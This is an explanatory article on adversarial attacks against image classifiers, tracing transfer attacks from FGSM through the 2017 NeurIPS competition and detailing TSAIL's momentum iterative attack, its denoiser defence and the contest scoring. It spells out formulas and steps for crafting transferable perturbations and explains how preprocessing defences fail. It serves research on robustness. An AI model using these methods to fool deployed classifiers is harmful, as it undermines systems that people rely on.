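# Momentum-based transfer attacks from Tsinghua's winning NeurIPS 2017 competition entries

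## What was known about transferable adversarial examples by early 2017

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts a person would hardly notice, and a classifier that had labelled it correctly then mislabels it. Many such photographs also fool classifiers the attacker has never had access to. Researchers call this property transferability, and an attack that relies on it a transfer attack.

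In 2017 a Tsinghua University team called TSAIL won all three tracks of a Google Brain competition on fooling and defending image classifiers. Its attack added momentum, a technique used to train neural networks, to an existing method. That method and most of what the competitors believed about transfer came from roughly the previous three years.

### What the attacker computes

An image classifier computes one raw score per class (the logits) from an image and converts these scores into probabilities. A loss function measures how badly the probabilities fit the correct label, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. Training computes how the loss changes with each of the model's weights and adjusts them to reduce it. An attacker with access to the model can instead keep the weights fixed and compute how the loss changes with each pixel value.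 This is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It has one number per pixel value, positive where brightening raises the loss and negative where darkening does.

A perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much an attack may change each pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a budget of 16 means that no value may change by more than 16 (an L-infinity bound). In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used budgets of 16 or less because people see such changes as faint noise, if they see them at all.

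In a white-box attack, the attacker has the parameters of the victim model, the one under attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks them and, unless stated otherwise, cannot test inputs on the victim either. The attacker instead builds the adversarial example on a surrogate model, whose parameters the attacker has, and hopes that it transfers to the victim. A non-targeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a particular wrong answer, such as "sea lion" for a picture of a pug. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that achieve the attack's aim.

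### One step or many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its correct label and $J$ the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, +1 or −1.

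If three pixels have values 120, 57 and 251 and gradients 0.008, −0.0002 and 0.003, a step of ε = 8 in the direction of each gradient's sign changes the values to 128, 49 and 259, and the last is then clipped to 255, the maximum. The second pixel moves as far as the first even though its gradient is forty times smaller. For small changes, the loss rises by roughly the sum of each gradient entry times the change in its pixel, here 0.064 + 0.0016 + 0.012, or about 0.08. Under this approximation, the loss rises most when every pixel uses its whole budget. The rise from three values is tiny, but a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, and their contributions add up. Goodfellow and colleagues went further and argued that networks behave almost linearly around an input, an assumption that measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later contradicted.

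The trouble with one big step is that a gradient describes the loss only near the point where one computes it. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\}$$

The clipping function keeps each value within ε of the original and within the range 0 to 255. They set the step size α to 1 and chose the number of steps by a rule of thumb that gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. They called this the basic iterative method, now commonly known as I-FGSM. In the example above, the first step gives 121, 56 and 252. If the gradient at the second pixel then turns positive, which can easily happen because it is so small, the next step returns that pixel to 57, whereas FGSM would have moved it to 49 in its single step.

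### How researchers found transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave the first demonstration of transfer in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which also introduced the term "adversarial examples". They wanted to know whether these examples were accidents of one network's training. Working mainly with MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, they split the 60,000 training images into two halves, trained networks on each half, and ran a slow numerical search for the smallest perturbation that fooled a given network. These minimal perturbations raised the error of networks trained on the other half to only 5 to 8 per cent, against 2 to 3 per cent for random noise of the same size. When the team enlarged the perturbations from an average of about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the error rose to between 22 and 50 per cent, while noise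 of that size still caused under 3 per cent. Adversarial examples could therefore transfer even between networks with no training images in common, but this took a bigger perturbation than fooling the original network did.

Goodfellow and colleagues saw transfer again with FGSM while testing adversarial training, a defence that mixes freshly made adversarial examples into the training data. On MNIST, the defence cut a network's error on white-box FGSM examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Examples built on the undefended network fooled the defended one 19.6 per cent of the time, and examples built on the defended network fooled the undefended one 40.9 per cent of the time.

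Both groups had the training data of the models they attacked. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, instead queried the victim model and received only a label for each input. They started with 100 or 150 images of digits, which in one run they had drawn themselves on a laptop trackpad. They had the victim label the images and trained a small substitute model on the results. They then doubled the set by adding a copy of each image, shifted slightly in the direction that changed the substitute's output fastest, and had the victim label the new images. After a few rounds, the substitute's decision boundaries resembled the victim's, and they ran FGSM on the substitute.

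A classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24 per cent of the adversarial images made with a substitute model, though the substitute itself classified only about 81 per cent of ordinary digits correctly. With simpler substitutes and 800 queries, models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19 and 88.94 per cent. These hosted models were easier targets than they sound, because Papernot and colleagues had created them under their own accounts by uploading MNIST to the companies' automatic training services. The perturbation budget of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, about 77 out of 255, would also be obvious on a photograph. The study did establish that an attacker who lacks a substitute can build one, and that it need not be a very good classifier.

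### Photographs, and several surrogates at once

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) was the first paper to study transfer at length on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs, which has a thousand classes compared with MNIST's ten. The study used five well-known networks (three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 images that all five classified correctly. Adversarial examples were built on one network, using an optimiser that ran for 100 steps, and tested on the other four.

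Larger perturbations again transferred better. Perturbations with an average deviation of 1 to 2 on the 0-to-255 scale always fooled the network they were made on, but the other networks still classified 84 to 100 per cent of the images correctly. With deviations around 23, the non-targeted attacks fooled the other networks 61 to 95 per cent of the time. Random noise of similar size left accuracy between 67 and 86 per cent, so the damage came from the direction of the change as well as its size.

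Targeted attacks rarely transferred. At the same large deviations, an image built to make one network predict a chosen label got that label from a different network 0 to 4 per cent of the time, and larger perturbations did not help. Single-step targeted attacks often failed even on their own surrogate. Liu and colleagues suggested that this was because a search along one line will usually miss the target label. When they plotted the labels the networks gave across a plane containing the gradient direction, they found at most 21 of the thousand classes.

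Their remedy was to attack several models together, on the hypothesis that an image which fools many models is likelier to fool one more. For a targeted attack with chosen label $y^*$, they minimised

$$-\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\, p_i(y^* \mid x^{adv})\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that surrogate $i$ gives to the chosen label and the weights $\alpha_i$ sum to one. In words, they averaged the models' probabilities and pushed the average towards the label. They used four networks with equal weights and kept the fifth as the victim. The chosen label now transferred 11 per cent of the time to GoogLeNet, 24 per cent to VGG-16 and 38 to 46 per cent to the ResNets. The victim being a ResNet helped, since two of the four surrogates were then ResNets too. Non-targeted attacks built the same way fooled the held-out network 94 to 100 per cent of the time, with a smaller deviation of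 about 17.

They also sent images to Clarifai, a commercial classification service whose model, training data and labels they did not know. Of the targeted examples from the four-network ensemble, 76 per cent received labels irrelevant to the picture and 18 per cent received labels close in meaning to the chosen one. For examples built on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57 and 2 per cent. Clarifai used its own vocabulary, so the researchers judged closeness by eye. The images behind every figure here had an average deviation above 16, which is more than a budget of ε = 16 allows.

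### Strong attacks and transferable attacks

The belief that the 2017 competitors inherited came largely from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, who had also introduced I-FGSM. They generated adversarial examples from 1,000 ImageNet images with ε = 16 and tested how well the examples transferred between four closely related networks, three versions of Inception v3 and one Inception v4. Besides FGSM and I-FGSM, they tried an iterative attack that moves the image towards the class the surrogate ranks least likely. The table gives the range of results across the networks, in per cent.

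| Attack | Error of the surrogate itself | Error of the other networks | Transfer rate, counting only examples that fooled the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62–70 | 45–55 | 47–59 |
| I-FGSM | 73–79 | 40–51 | 30–46 |
| Iterative, least likely class | 99–100 | 27–35 | 9–15 |

Attacks that were stronger on their own surrogate transferred worse. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative methods might overfit the surrogate by exploiting details of its parameters that other networks do not share, but said they had not investigated this further. The lasting conclusion was that one-step attacks transfer but are weak, while iterative attacks are strong on the surrogate but transfer poorly.

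The evidence that iterative attacks transfer worse than one-step attacks was weak. The gap between FGSM and I-FGSM is wide only in the last column. Over all images it shrinks to a few points, and those error rates include the roughly one fifth of images that the networks misclassify without any attack. The least-likely-class attack is targeted, which may explain its poor transfer as much as its many steps do. Liu and colleagues found that an iterative attack could transfer better. When they used four surrogates and a deviation of about 17, the held-out network still classified 19 to 23 per cent of the images correctly under their one-step attack, but at most 6 per cent under their 100-step attack. Iteration could therefore help transfer if something stopped it from fitting a single model too closely.

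### The leading defence

Kurakin and colleagues also ran adversarial training on ImageNet, using one-step examples to reduce computation. The accuracy of their Inception v3 against one-step attacks with ε = 16 rose from 29.5 to 73.9 per cent, but its accuracy against the iterative least-likely-class attack was 1.5 per cent. They found the trade-off between attack strength and transferability somewhat reassuring, because a black-box attacker cannot make much use of iterative examples if they seldom transfer.

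In May 2017, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that the one-step result was misleading too. A model that generates its own adversarial examples during training can reach a low loss either by becoming robust or by distorting its loss surface near each image, so that its gradient no longer gives a useful attack direction and the one-step attack produces weak examples. The second outcome is a form of gradient masking, and the adversarially trained Inception v3 showed signs of it. One-step examples built on the model itself gave an error of 26.6 per cent, while examples from undefended networks gave 35 to 36 per cent, so an attacker did better without using the model's weights. The MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues had shown a slight version of this, with 19.6 per cent error on transferred examples against 17.9 per cent on its own. Adding a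 small random step before the gradient step, to move away from the distorted region, raised Inception v3's white-box error to 64.8 per cent.

Ensemble adversarial training addresses this problem by building some of the training examples on other models. For each batch, it picks a source at random, either the model being trained or one of two or three finished models with fixed weights, and builds one-step adversarial examples on it. The model being trained cannot affect the gradients of the fixed models, so distorting its own loss surface does not weaken the examples built on them.

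Tramèr and colleagues tested the models with 20 black-box attacks, built on networks not used in training, and recorded each model's highest error rate. For Inception v3, this was 51.2 per cent without a defence, 40.8 per cent with ordinary adversarial training and about 34 per cent with ensemble adversarial training. For the larger Inception ResNet v2, the corresponding rates were 44.4, 34.5 and 27.0 per cent. The ensemble-trained version of that model misclassified 20.2 per cent of images even without an attack.

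Researchers had already made digit classifiers robust with a stronger form of training that used multi-step examples, but each extra step requires another full pass through the network. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) was the first to apply this approach to ImageNet, using 53 parallel workers. By late 2018, multi-step training was the best defence known, according to *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018). In 2017, ensemble adversarial training had little competition as a defence for photograph classifiers.

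White-box iterative attacks were still about as damaging to models trained with ensemble adversarial training as to earlier ones. Tramèr and colleagues accepted this because iterative examples matter to a black-box attacker only if they transfer, and in their tests the most damaging black-box attack was plain FGSM. Attacking all their held-out networks together, as Liu and colleagues had done, was no stronger than attacking them one at a time. They also derived a limit on the error under future black-box attacks, but only for attacks not much stronger, on average, than the ones used in training. The defence therefore relied on the believed trade-off that iterative attacks are stronger against the model they are run on but transfer less well. Tsinghua's momentum update was meant to let an iterative attack keep its strength on a new model, which would put both the trade-off and the defence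 in doubt.

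## The 2017 competition and Tsinghua's three wins

In May 2017 Google Brain announced a contest that would test both the trade-off and the defence. The organisers, Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio, had reported the trade-off the year before. They thought researchers had no good way to judge each other's methods, because someone who proposes a defence usually picks the attacks it faces, and an attack may look strong only because its inventor implemented the opposing defence badly. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) argued in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, a report written jointly with the top teams, that a contest between independent teams is weaker evidence than a proof but much closer to a real security problem than an inventor's test of their own defence.

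The contest was part of the first competition track at NeurIPS, then called NIPS. According to NeurIPS's *NIPS 2017 Competition Track* (2017), the conference picked five contests from 23 proposals, and this one ran from 4 July to 1 October with no prize money. Teams uploaded their entries through Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests.

### The rules

The competition had three tracks, for non-targeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Attackers submitted a program that altered images, and defenders submitted a classifier. In the targeted track, the attack program also received a target label for each image. After the deadline the organisers ran every attack against every defence.

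The organisers scored the final on 5,000 secret images that had never appeared in a public dataset, and gave the teams another 1,000 for development. An existing ImageNet classifier had labelled the images and people had then checked the labels, so teams could reuse ordinary ImageNet networks. This also meant that at least one ordinary network had classified every image correctly, which made the set easy. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, a report on the following year's contest, tested five ordinary and defended classifiers on the development images and found error rates of only 1.7 to 3.5 per cent without an attack. In the final, the two best defences misclassified 4.7 and 7.6 per cent of the attacked images, so the attacks probably caused most, but not all, of their errors.

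The images went to the programs in batches of 100. For each batch, the organisers drew a perturbation budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 at random and passed it to the attack program. They clipped any larger change to a pixel value to that limit. Each program had 500 seconds per batch, or five seconds per image, on a machine with a single Tesla K80 graphics card. The time limit kept costs down, since testing 107 defences against 156 attacks on 50 batches took about 835,000 runs, which the organisers spread over 100 cloud machines. It also made attackers choose between more steps and more surrogates, because both take time. TSAIL's non-targeted attack took a median of 423 seconds per batch, and the third-placed one took 497.

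Nobody could inspect or query an opponent's model, so formally this was a black-box contest. But most defenders started from the same few public networks, including the ensemble-trained ones of Tramèr and colleagues, and attackers could download those too. Xie, Wang and colleagues, who came second in the defence track, remark in their slides, *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, that almost all the top attackers had included the team's base model. They regarded their entry as a defence against white-box attack.

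Three optional development rounds, on 1 August, 1 September and 15 September, let teams see how they stood. The most robust model from Tramèr and colleagues won the defence track in the first round. The final on 1 October had 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. The organisers' baseline, an ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, came 56th among the defences.

### From points to scores

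An attack earned one point each time one defence mislabelled one of its images. The score of a non-targeted attack $a$ was

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{|D|\,N}\sum_{d \in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[\,d(a(I_k)) \neq y_k\,\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of defences, $N$ is the number of images, $I_k$ is the $k$-th image and $y_k$ its correct label. The square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. For a targeted attack, the statement becomes "the defence gives the chosen label". For a defence $d$, the sum runs over the set $A$ of all attacks, targeted and non-targeted together, and counts correct answers:

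$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[\,d(a(I_k)) = y_k\,\big]$$

An attack's score was its success rate averaged over the defences, and a defence's score was its accuracy averaged over the attacks. Any attack or defence that failed to process all the images was excluded from $A$ or $D$, so that nobody gained or lost from an opponent's crash.

Dividing an entry's published points by its score gives the number of attempts, which shows how many opposing entries counted. TSAIL's non-targeted attack earned 410,363 points and a score of 0.781644, which implies 525,000 attempts, or 105 defences times 5,000 images. Two of the 107 defences must have dropped out. TSAIL's defence earned 691,044 points and a score of 0.953164, which implies 725,000 attempts, or 145 of the 156 attacks.

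Transfer was valuable because scores were averaged over all the defences. Suppose an attack fools ten of the 105 defences every time, because it was built on exactly the networks they use, and fools the other 95 only 20 per cent of the time. It scores (10 × 1 + 95 × 0.2) / 105, or about 0.28. An attack that fools every defence half the time scores 0.50. Attackers did not know which 105 defences they would meet, so they needed images that fool classifiers in general. Failing that, they could bet on the public networks that many defenders would reuse. Either approach could raise the score, so a high score does not show which one worked.

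Averaging also limits the effect of any single defence. A defence that resists an attack completely lowers that attack's score by at most 1/105 of the maximum, a little under 0.01.

### Three first places

The team had six members, all from Tsinghua's computer science department: Yinpeng Dong, Fangzhou Liao, Ming Liang, Tianyu Pang, Jun Zhu and Xiaolin Hu. TSAIL is the name of Zhu's machine learning group. Dong's page at Tsinghua University credits the wins to himself, Liao and Pang, and lists his bachelor's degree as awarded in July 2017, the month the contest opened. Both attack entries used the method in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017), which adds up the gradients of earlier steps to steady an iterative attack on several public networks at once.

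| Track | TSAIL | Runner-up | Best baseline from the organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted attack | 0.7816 | 0.7769 (Sangxia Huang) | 0.3464 (FGSM) |
| Targeted attack | 0.4022 | 0.3688 (Sangxia Huang) | 0.1998 (iterative attack) |
| Defence | 0.9532 | 0.9235 (Xie and colleagues) | 0.7729 (ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2) |

The non-targeted win was very narrow. TSAIL finished 2,514 points ahead of Huang, a researcher at Sony Mobile who competed alone, a margin of 24 images per defence out of 5,000. The order would have reversed with one more defence on which Huang's attack beat TSAIL's by slightly more than 50 percentage points.

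The win also does not establish that momentum was the reason for it. Huang's entry ran an iterative attack without momentum on seven networks, and at each step averaged the gradient over a few randomly perturbed and slightly distorted copies of the image. Sharma and colleagues thought momentum gave TSAIL its edge, but they also noted that most participants used some form of iterative attack on an ensemble. Teams differed in their surrogates, numbers of steps and much else, so the contest cannot isolate the effect of any one ingredient. That requires experiments that change only momentum, which Dong and colleagues ran separately.

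The contest is better evidence on the trade-off. Iterative attacks came first, second and fifth in the non-targeted track, each with more than twice the score of the one-step baseline, although the belief in 2016 was that they transfer poorly. Huang also measured transfer directly on ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 16 and three held-out networks. The images fooled an undefended Inception v4 91.7 per cent of the time, and two ensemble-trained versions of Inception v3 62.8 and 58.1 per cent. Two of the seven surrogates had also been adversarially trained, which probably helped, but ensemble adversarial training was supposed to resist this sort of attack.

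TSAIL won the targeted track by a wider margin, 17,555 points or 3.3 percentage points, but this win has less to do with transfer. The team reported in Kurakin and colleagues that it had seen no transfer in its targeted tests, so it attacked public networks as white-box models. The third-placed team, FatFingers, built ten-step targeted attacks on single networks, and other networks almost never gave the chosen label, as Liu and colleagues had found a year earlier. Huang wrote that his targeted attack did not transfer well either, and that the random distortions that helped in the non-targeted track badly hurt this one, even against the surrogates themselves. A targeted score of 0.40 therefore mostly reflects how many defenders had built on networks that the attackers guessed. It is an impressive score for an attacker who can guess, which is realistic when everybody downloads the same models.

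TSAIL's largest lead was in the defence track. Its defence made 33,956 errors, against 55,445 for the runner-up, which is 39 per cent fewer.

### The winning defence

The defence put a denoiser, a second network that cleans up the image, in front of an existing classifier. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first trained the denoiser to make the cleaned pixels match the original's as closely as possible. On adversarial images with a budget of 16, built on the protected classifier or on an ensemble containing it, this removed over 60 per cent of the pixel error but left accuracy at 14 per cent, the same as with no defence. The remaining noise grew from layer to layer inside the classifier, until the top layers were almost as badly disturbed as before. Liao and colleagues then ran the original image $x$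 and the cleaned image $\hat{x}$ through the classifier and penalised the difference in a high layer, $L = \lVert f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \rVert_1$, where $f_l$ is the output of layer $l$. The denoiser learned to remove whatever would mislead the classifier, regardless of how the pixels looked, and its cleaned images had more pixel noise than the adversarial ones. Accuracy on the same test images rose to between 67 and 73 per cent depending on the variant, against 58 per cent for an ensemble-trained Inception v3. For the contest, they used the top convolutional layer for this comparison and produced training images with 14 kinds of attack, mostly iterative attacks on ensembles. They trained one denoiser for each of four public networks and averaged the networks' logits. This high-level representation guided denoiser, or HGD, took about 50 seconds per batch, while the next four entries took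 between 86 and 127.

The attacks in those tests used the classifier's weights but ignored the denoiser. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, saying that "oblivious" would be the right word for what they call white-box attacks. Attackers in the contest could likewise download all four classifiers but had no way of knowing that TSAIL had put a denoiser in front of them.

Other teams near the top relied on the same gap. Xie and colleagues resized each image by a random amount, padded it with zeros at random positions and averaged the predictions over 30 such versions. This raised the score of a public ensemble-trained network from 0.773 to 0.924 without any training. Yerkebulan Berdibekov, an independent entrant, came fourth by running a two-by-two median filter over the image before passing it to public adversarially trained models. Kurakin and colleagues point out that defences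 which preprocess the image can work in practice against black-box attacks but have failed against attackers who know about them. The denoiser later failed against such attackers too, as well as against better transfer attacks.

### The worst-case scores

After the contest, the organisers calculated a second score for each entry: a non-targeted attack's lowest success rate against any defence, or a defence's lowest accuracy under any attack. No team had reason to optimise for these scores, and they rank the entries quite differently. The first table shows the top five non-targeted attacks and the baseline.

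| Non-targeted attack | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| TSAIL (1st) | 0.7816 | 0.1364 |
| Sangxia Huang (2nd) | 0.7769 | 0.3412 |
| Stanford & Sun (3rd) | 0.7740 | 0.2722 |
| Preferred Networks (4th) | 0.7690 | 0.1352 |
| toshi_k (5th) | 0.7556 | 0.3322 |
| FGSM baseline (44th) | 0.3464 | 0.0174 |

One defence mislabelled only 682 of TSAIL's 5,000 images, while every defence mislabelled at least 1,706 of Huang's. The FGSM baseline's lowest error rate against any defence was 1.7 per cent, about what a good classifier gets on untouched images, which suggests that FGSM had no effect on at least one defence.

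The two attacks with the best worst-case results both avoid depending on the exact position of each pixel. Huang averaged gradients over distorted copies of the image. *Kaggle NIPS Competitions 2017*, by the fifth-placed entrant, toshi-k, describes attacking only three public networks, with 15 steps, but blurring the gradient across neighbouring pixels to encourage transfer. Defences that resize, pad or filter the image disturb exact pixel positions, which could explain why neither attack failed against any opponent as badly as TSAIL's did against its worst. This is a guess from two entries, and nothing in the contest tested it.

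Among the defences the two scores come apart even further.

| Defence | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| TSAIL (1st) | 0.9532 | 0.1184 |
| Xie and colleagues (2nd) | 0.9235 | 0.2520 |
| Anil Thomas (3rd) | 0.9148 | 0.2666 |
| Yerkebulan Berdibekov (4th) | 0.9120 | 0.2920 |
| Stanford & Suns (5th) | 0.9106 | 0.0682 |
| Rafael Moraes (24th) | 0.8717 | 0.5358 |
| Ensemble-trained baseline (56th) | 0.7729 | 0.0186 |

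TSAIL's denoiser classified 592 of 5,000 images correctly against one of the 145 attacks. That attack accounted for 13 per cent of the denoiser's errors in the contest, and without it the denoiser's average accuracy would have been 0.959. Rafael Moraes's entry made almost three times as many errors overall but classified at least 2,679 images correctly against every attack.

The worst case is more relevant than the average for protecting a system, since a real attacker who finds an attack that works will keep using it. Averaging over all the submitted attacks also makes defences look stronger than they are, because the average includes weak attacks and targeted attacks, which aim for a specific wrong answer rather than any wrong answer. The best attack could fool defences 78 per cent of the time while the best defence was right 95 per cent of the time because the attack's average includes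 many weak defences and the defence's average includes many weak attacks. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that models can achieve high average accuracy but remain vulnerable to an adversary who finds the right examples.

The worst-case score also has a weakness, because a single opponent determines it. It was useless for comparing attacks in the targeted track, where every attack scored 0. For each attack, at least one defence never gave the chosen label, and a bad classifier can do that as easily as a good one.

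A third way of ranking the attacks produced a third winner, Takuya Akiba's team at the Japanese company Preferred Networks. The team had used 128 graphics cards to train a neural network that turns a photograph into an adversarial example in one pass. The network needed only 76 seconds per batch, and many classifiers labelled its outputs as jigsaw puzzles. Akiba, in *NIPS'17 Adversarial Learning Competition*, reports that one participant reranked the attacks in the style of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, in which links from highly ranked pages count for more. His team came first in this ranking, and he concluded that its attack was especially effective against the top defences. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the attack's worst-case score of 0.1352, the lowest of the top five, unless the defence that resisted it was not one of the best overall.

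Akiba's view gained some support a year later. The 2018 contest doubled the largest budget to 32 and cut the time per image from five seconds to one. Sharma and colleagues first entered TSAIL's momentum attack with seven steps instead of ten, and it placed seventh in a development round. They then switched to the kind of trained network Akiba's team had used, doubled the size of its perturbations, and won the non-targeted track.

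## How the momentum attack works

TSAIL's attack, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), makes one change to I-FGSM. I-FGSM bases the direction of each step on the latest gradient alone, while MI-FGSM uses a running total of all the gradients so far. In 1964 Boris Polyak proposed giving the search for a function's minimum some inertia, like a heavy ball that rolls past small bumps instead of stopping at each one. MI-FGSM uses the same arithmetic to look for a maximum of the loss.

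### The algorithm

The attacker starts from the original image, $x_0 = x$, and an empty total, $g_0 = 0$, and chooses a number of steps $T$ and a decay factor $\mu$. Dong and colleagues then repeat two lines $T$ times:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y) \rVert_1}$$

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\varepsilon}{T}$$

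MI-FGSM uses the same gradient as I-FGSM, $\nabla_x J(x_t, y)$, computed on the surrogate at the current image. Each step needs one gradient, so momentum adds almost no running time. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten-step attacks on a ResNet-34 took 20.7 seconds with I-FGSM and 20.9 seconds with MI-FGSM.

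The denominator is the gradient's L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so after the division these absolute values add up to 1. I-FGSM doesn't need this division, because dividing a whole gradient by a positive number leaves every sign unchanged. It matters once the attack adds gradients from different steps, because the size of these gradients varied a good deal, as Dong and colleagues noticed. One reason is that the gradient of the usual loss scales with $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the surrogate gives the correct class. If $p$ is 0.999 on the untouched photograph, this factor is 0.001, and it is close to 1 once the surrogate is thoroughly fooled. In a plain sum, the late gradients could then outweigh the early ones a thousandfold. Normalisation puts the gradients from all steps on the same scale, and Dong and colleagues remark that any other norm would do.

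The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the old total carries over to the next step, so a gradient from $s$ steps ago has weight $\mu^s$. With $\mu = 0$, MI-FGSM is the same as I-FGSM. With $\mu = 1$, the value TSAIL used, $g_{t+1}$ is the sum of all the normalised gradients so far. Values above 1 give older gradients more weight than newer ones. After ten steps with $\mu = 2$, the first gradient has a weight of 512 and the other nine have a combined weight of 511. If $\mu$ grows without limit, the first gradient determines every sign, the $T$ steps all point the same way, and the attack becomes FGSM.

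Like the older attacks, the update uses only the sign of the accumulated gradient. Each of the $T$ steps changes a pixel by at most $\varepsilon/T$, so no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$ in total. The version on the poster by Dong and colleagues also includes a clipping function, which an attacker needs if the steps are larger.

With this step size, a pixel value reaches the edge of the budget only if it moves the same way at every step. If it moves the other way in $k$ of the $T$ steps, it ends $\varepsilon(1 - 2k/T)$ from where it started. With $\varepsilon = 16$ and ten steps of 1.6, three steps the other way leave it 6.4 from its starting value.

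### Two pixels, four steps

In this example, an image has two pixel values, the budget is 8 and each attack takes four steps, so $\alpha = 2$. The normalised gradients at the four steps are (0.6, 0.4), (0.9, −0.1), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.9, −0.1), and $\mu = 1$. The table shows how far each attack has moved the two values from the original.

| Step | Normalised gradient | I-FGSM has moved | Running total $g$ | MI-FGSM has moved |
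|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (2, 2) | (0.6, 0.4) | (2, 2) |
| 2 | (0.9, −0.1) | (4, 0) | (1.5, 0.3) | (4, 4) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.4) | (6, 2) | (2.1, 0.7) | (6, 6) |
| 4 | (0.9, −0.1) | (8, 0) | (3.0, 0.6) | (8, 8) |

The gradient for the first pixel is always positive, and both attacks push that pixel to the edge of the budget. The gradient for the second pixel alternates between fairly strong positive values and weak negative ones. I-FGSM moves the pixel by 2 either way, so the moves cancel and the pixel ends where it began. MI-FGSM keeps a running total of the gradients, which takes their sizes into account. The total for the second pixel stays positive, so the pixel goes up at every step.

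Momentum makes MI-FGSM less greedy than I-FGSM in raising the surrogate's loss. At the second and fourth steps, MI-FGSM moves the second pixel against the current gradient. If the normalised gradients were also the true ones, I-FGSM would raise the surrogate's loss by about 2 at each step and 8 in all, compared with 7.2 for MI-FGSM.

The example holds the gradients fixed so that the two attacks can be compared line by line, but real gradients change as the image changes. After the second step the two attacks have produced different images, so their gradients would differ from the third step on. A strong negative gradient may then reverse the sign of the accumulated total for a pixel whose value momentum has been increasing.

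### Results with one surrogate

Dong and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. They kept only those that all seven of their networks classified correctly, so every error is due to the attack. Four of the networks were trained normally: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception ResNet v2 and a 152-layer ResNet. The other three were the ensemble-trained networks of Tramèr and colleagues. The budget was 16, and both iterative attacks ran for ten steps. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for adversarial examples built on Inception v3.

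| Victim | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 itself (white-box) | 72.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Inception v4 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 48.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3 | 16.2 | 35.6 |
| Inception v3, ensemble-trained with three fixed models | 11.3 | 7.5 | 15.1 |
| Inception v3, ensemble-trained with four fixed models | 10.9 | 6.4 | 15.2 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble-trained | 4.8 | 4.1 | 7.8 |

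The other three surrogates gave the same pattern. Over the twelve pairs in which both surrogate and victim had ordinary training, the average success rate was 28.6 per cent for FGSM, 24.2 for I-FGSM and 52.4 for MI-FGSM. Against the surrogate itself, MI-FGSM's success rate was always at least 98.5 per cent, while FGSM's was between 55 and 73. MI-FGSM therefore kept the white-box strength of an iterative method and transferred about twice as well as either predecessor. I-FGSM again transferred worse than FGSM on average, but the difference was small, and I-FGSM transferred better in two of the twelve pairs.

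With a single surrogate model, the average success rates against the ensemble-trained networks were 10.6 per cent for FGSM, 7.0 per cent for I-FGSM and 17.0 per cent for the momentum attack. Momentum more than doubled the rate of I-FGSM here as well, but Dong and colleagues still called the attack ineffective in this setting. Ensemble training was the best defence of 2017, and only attacks that used several surrogates at once seriously weakened it.

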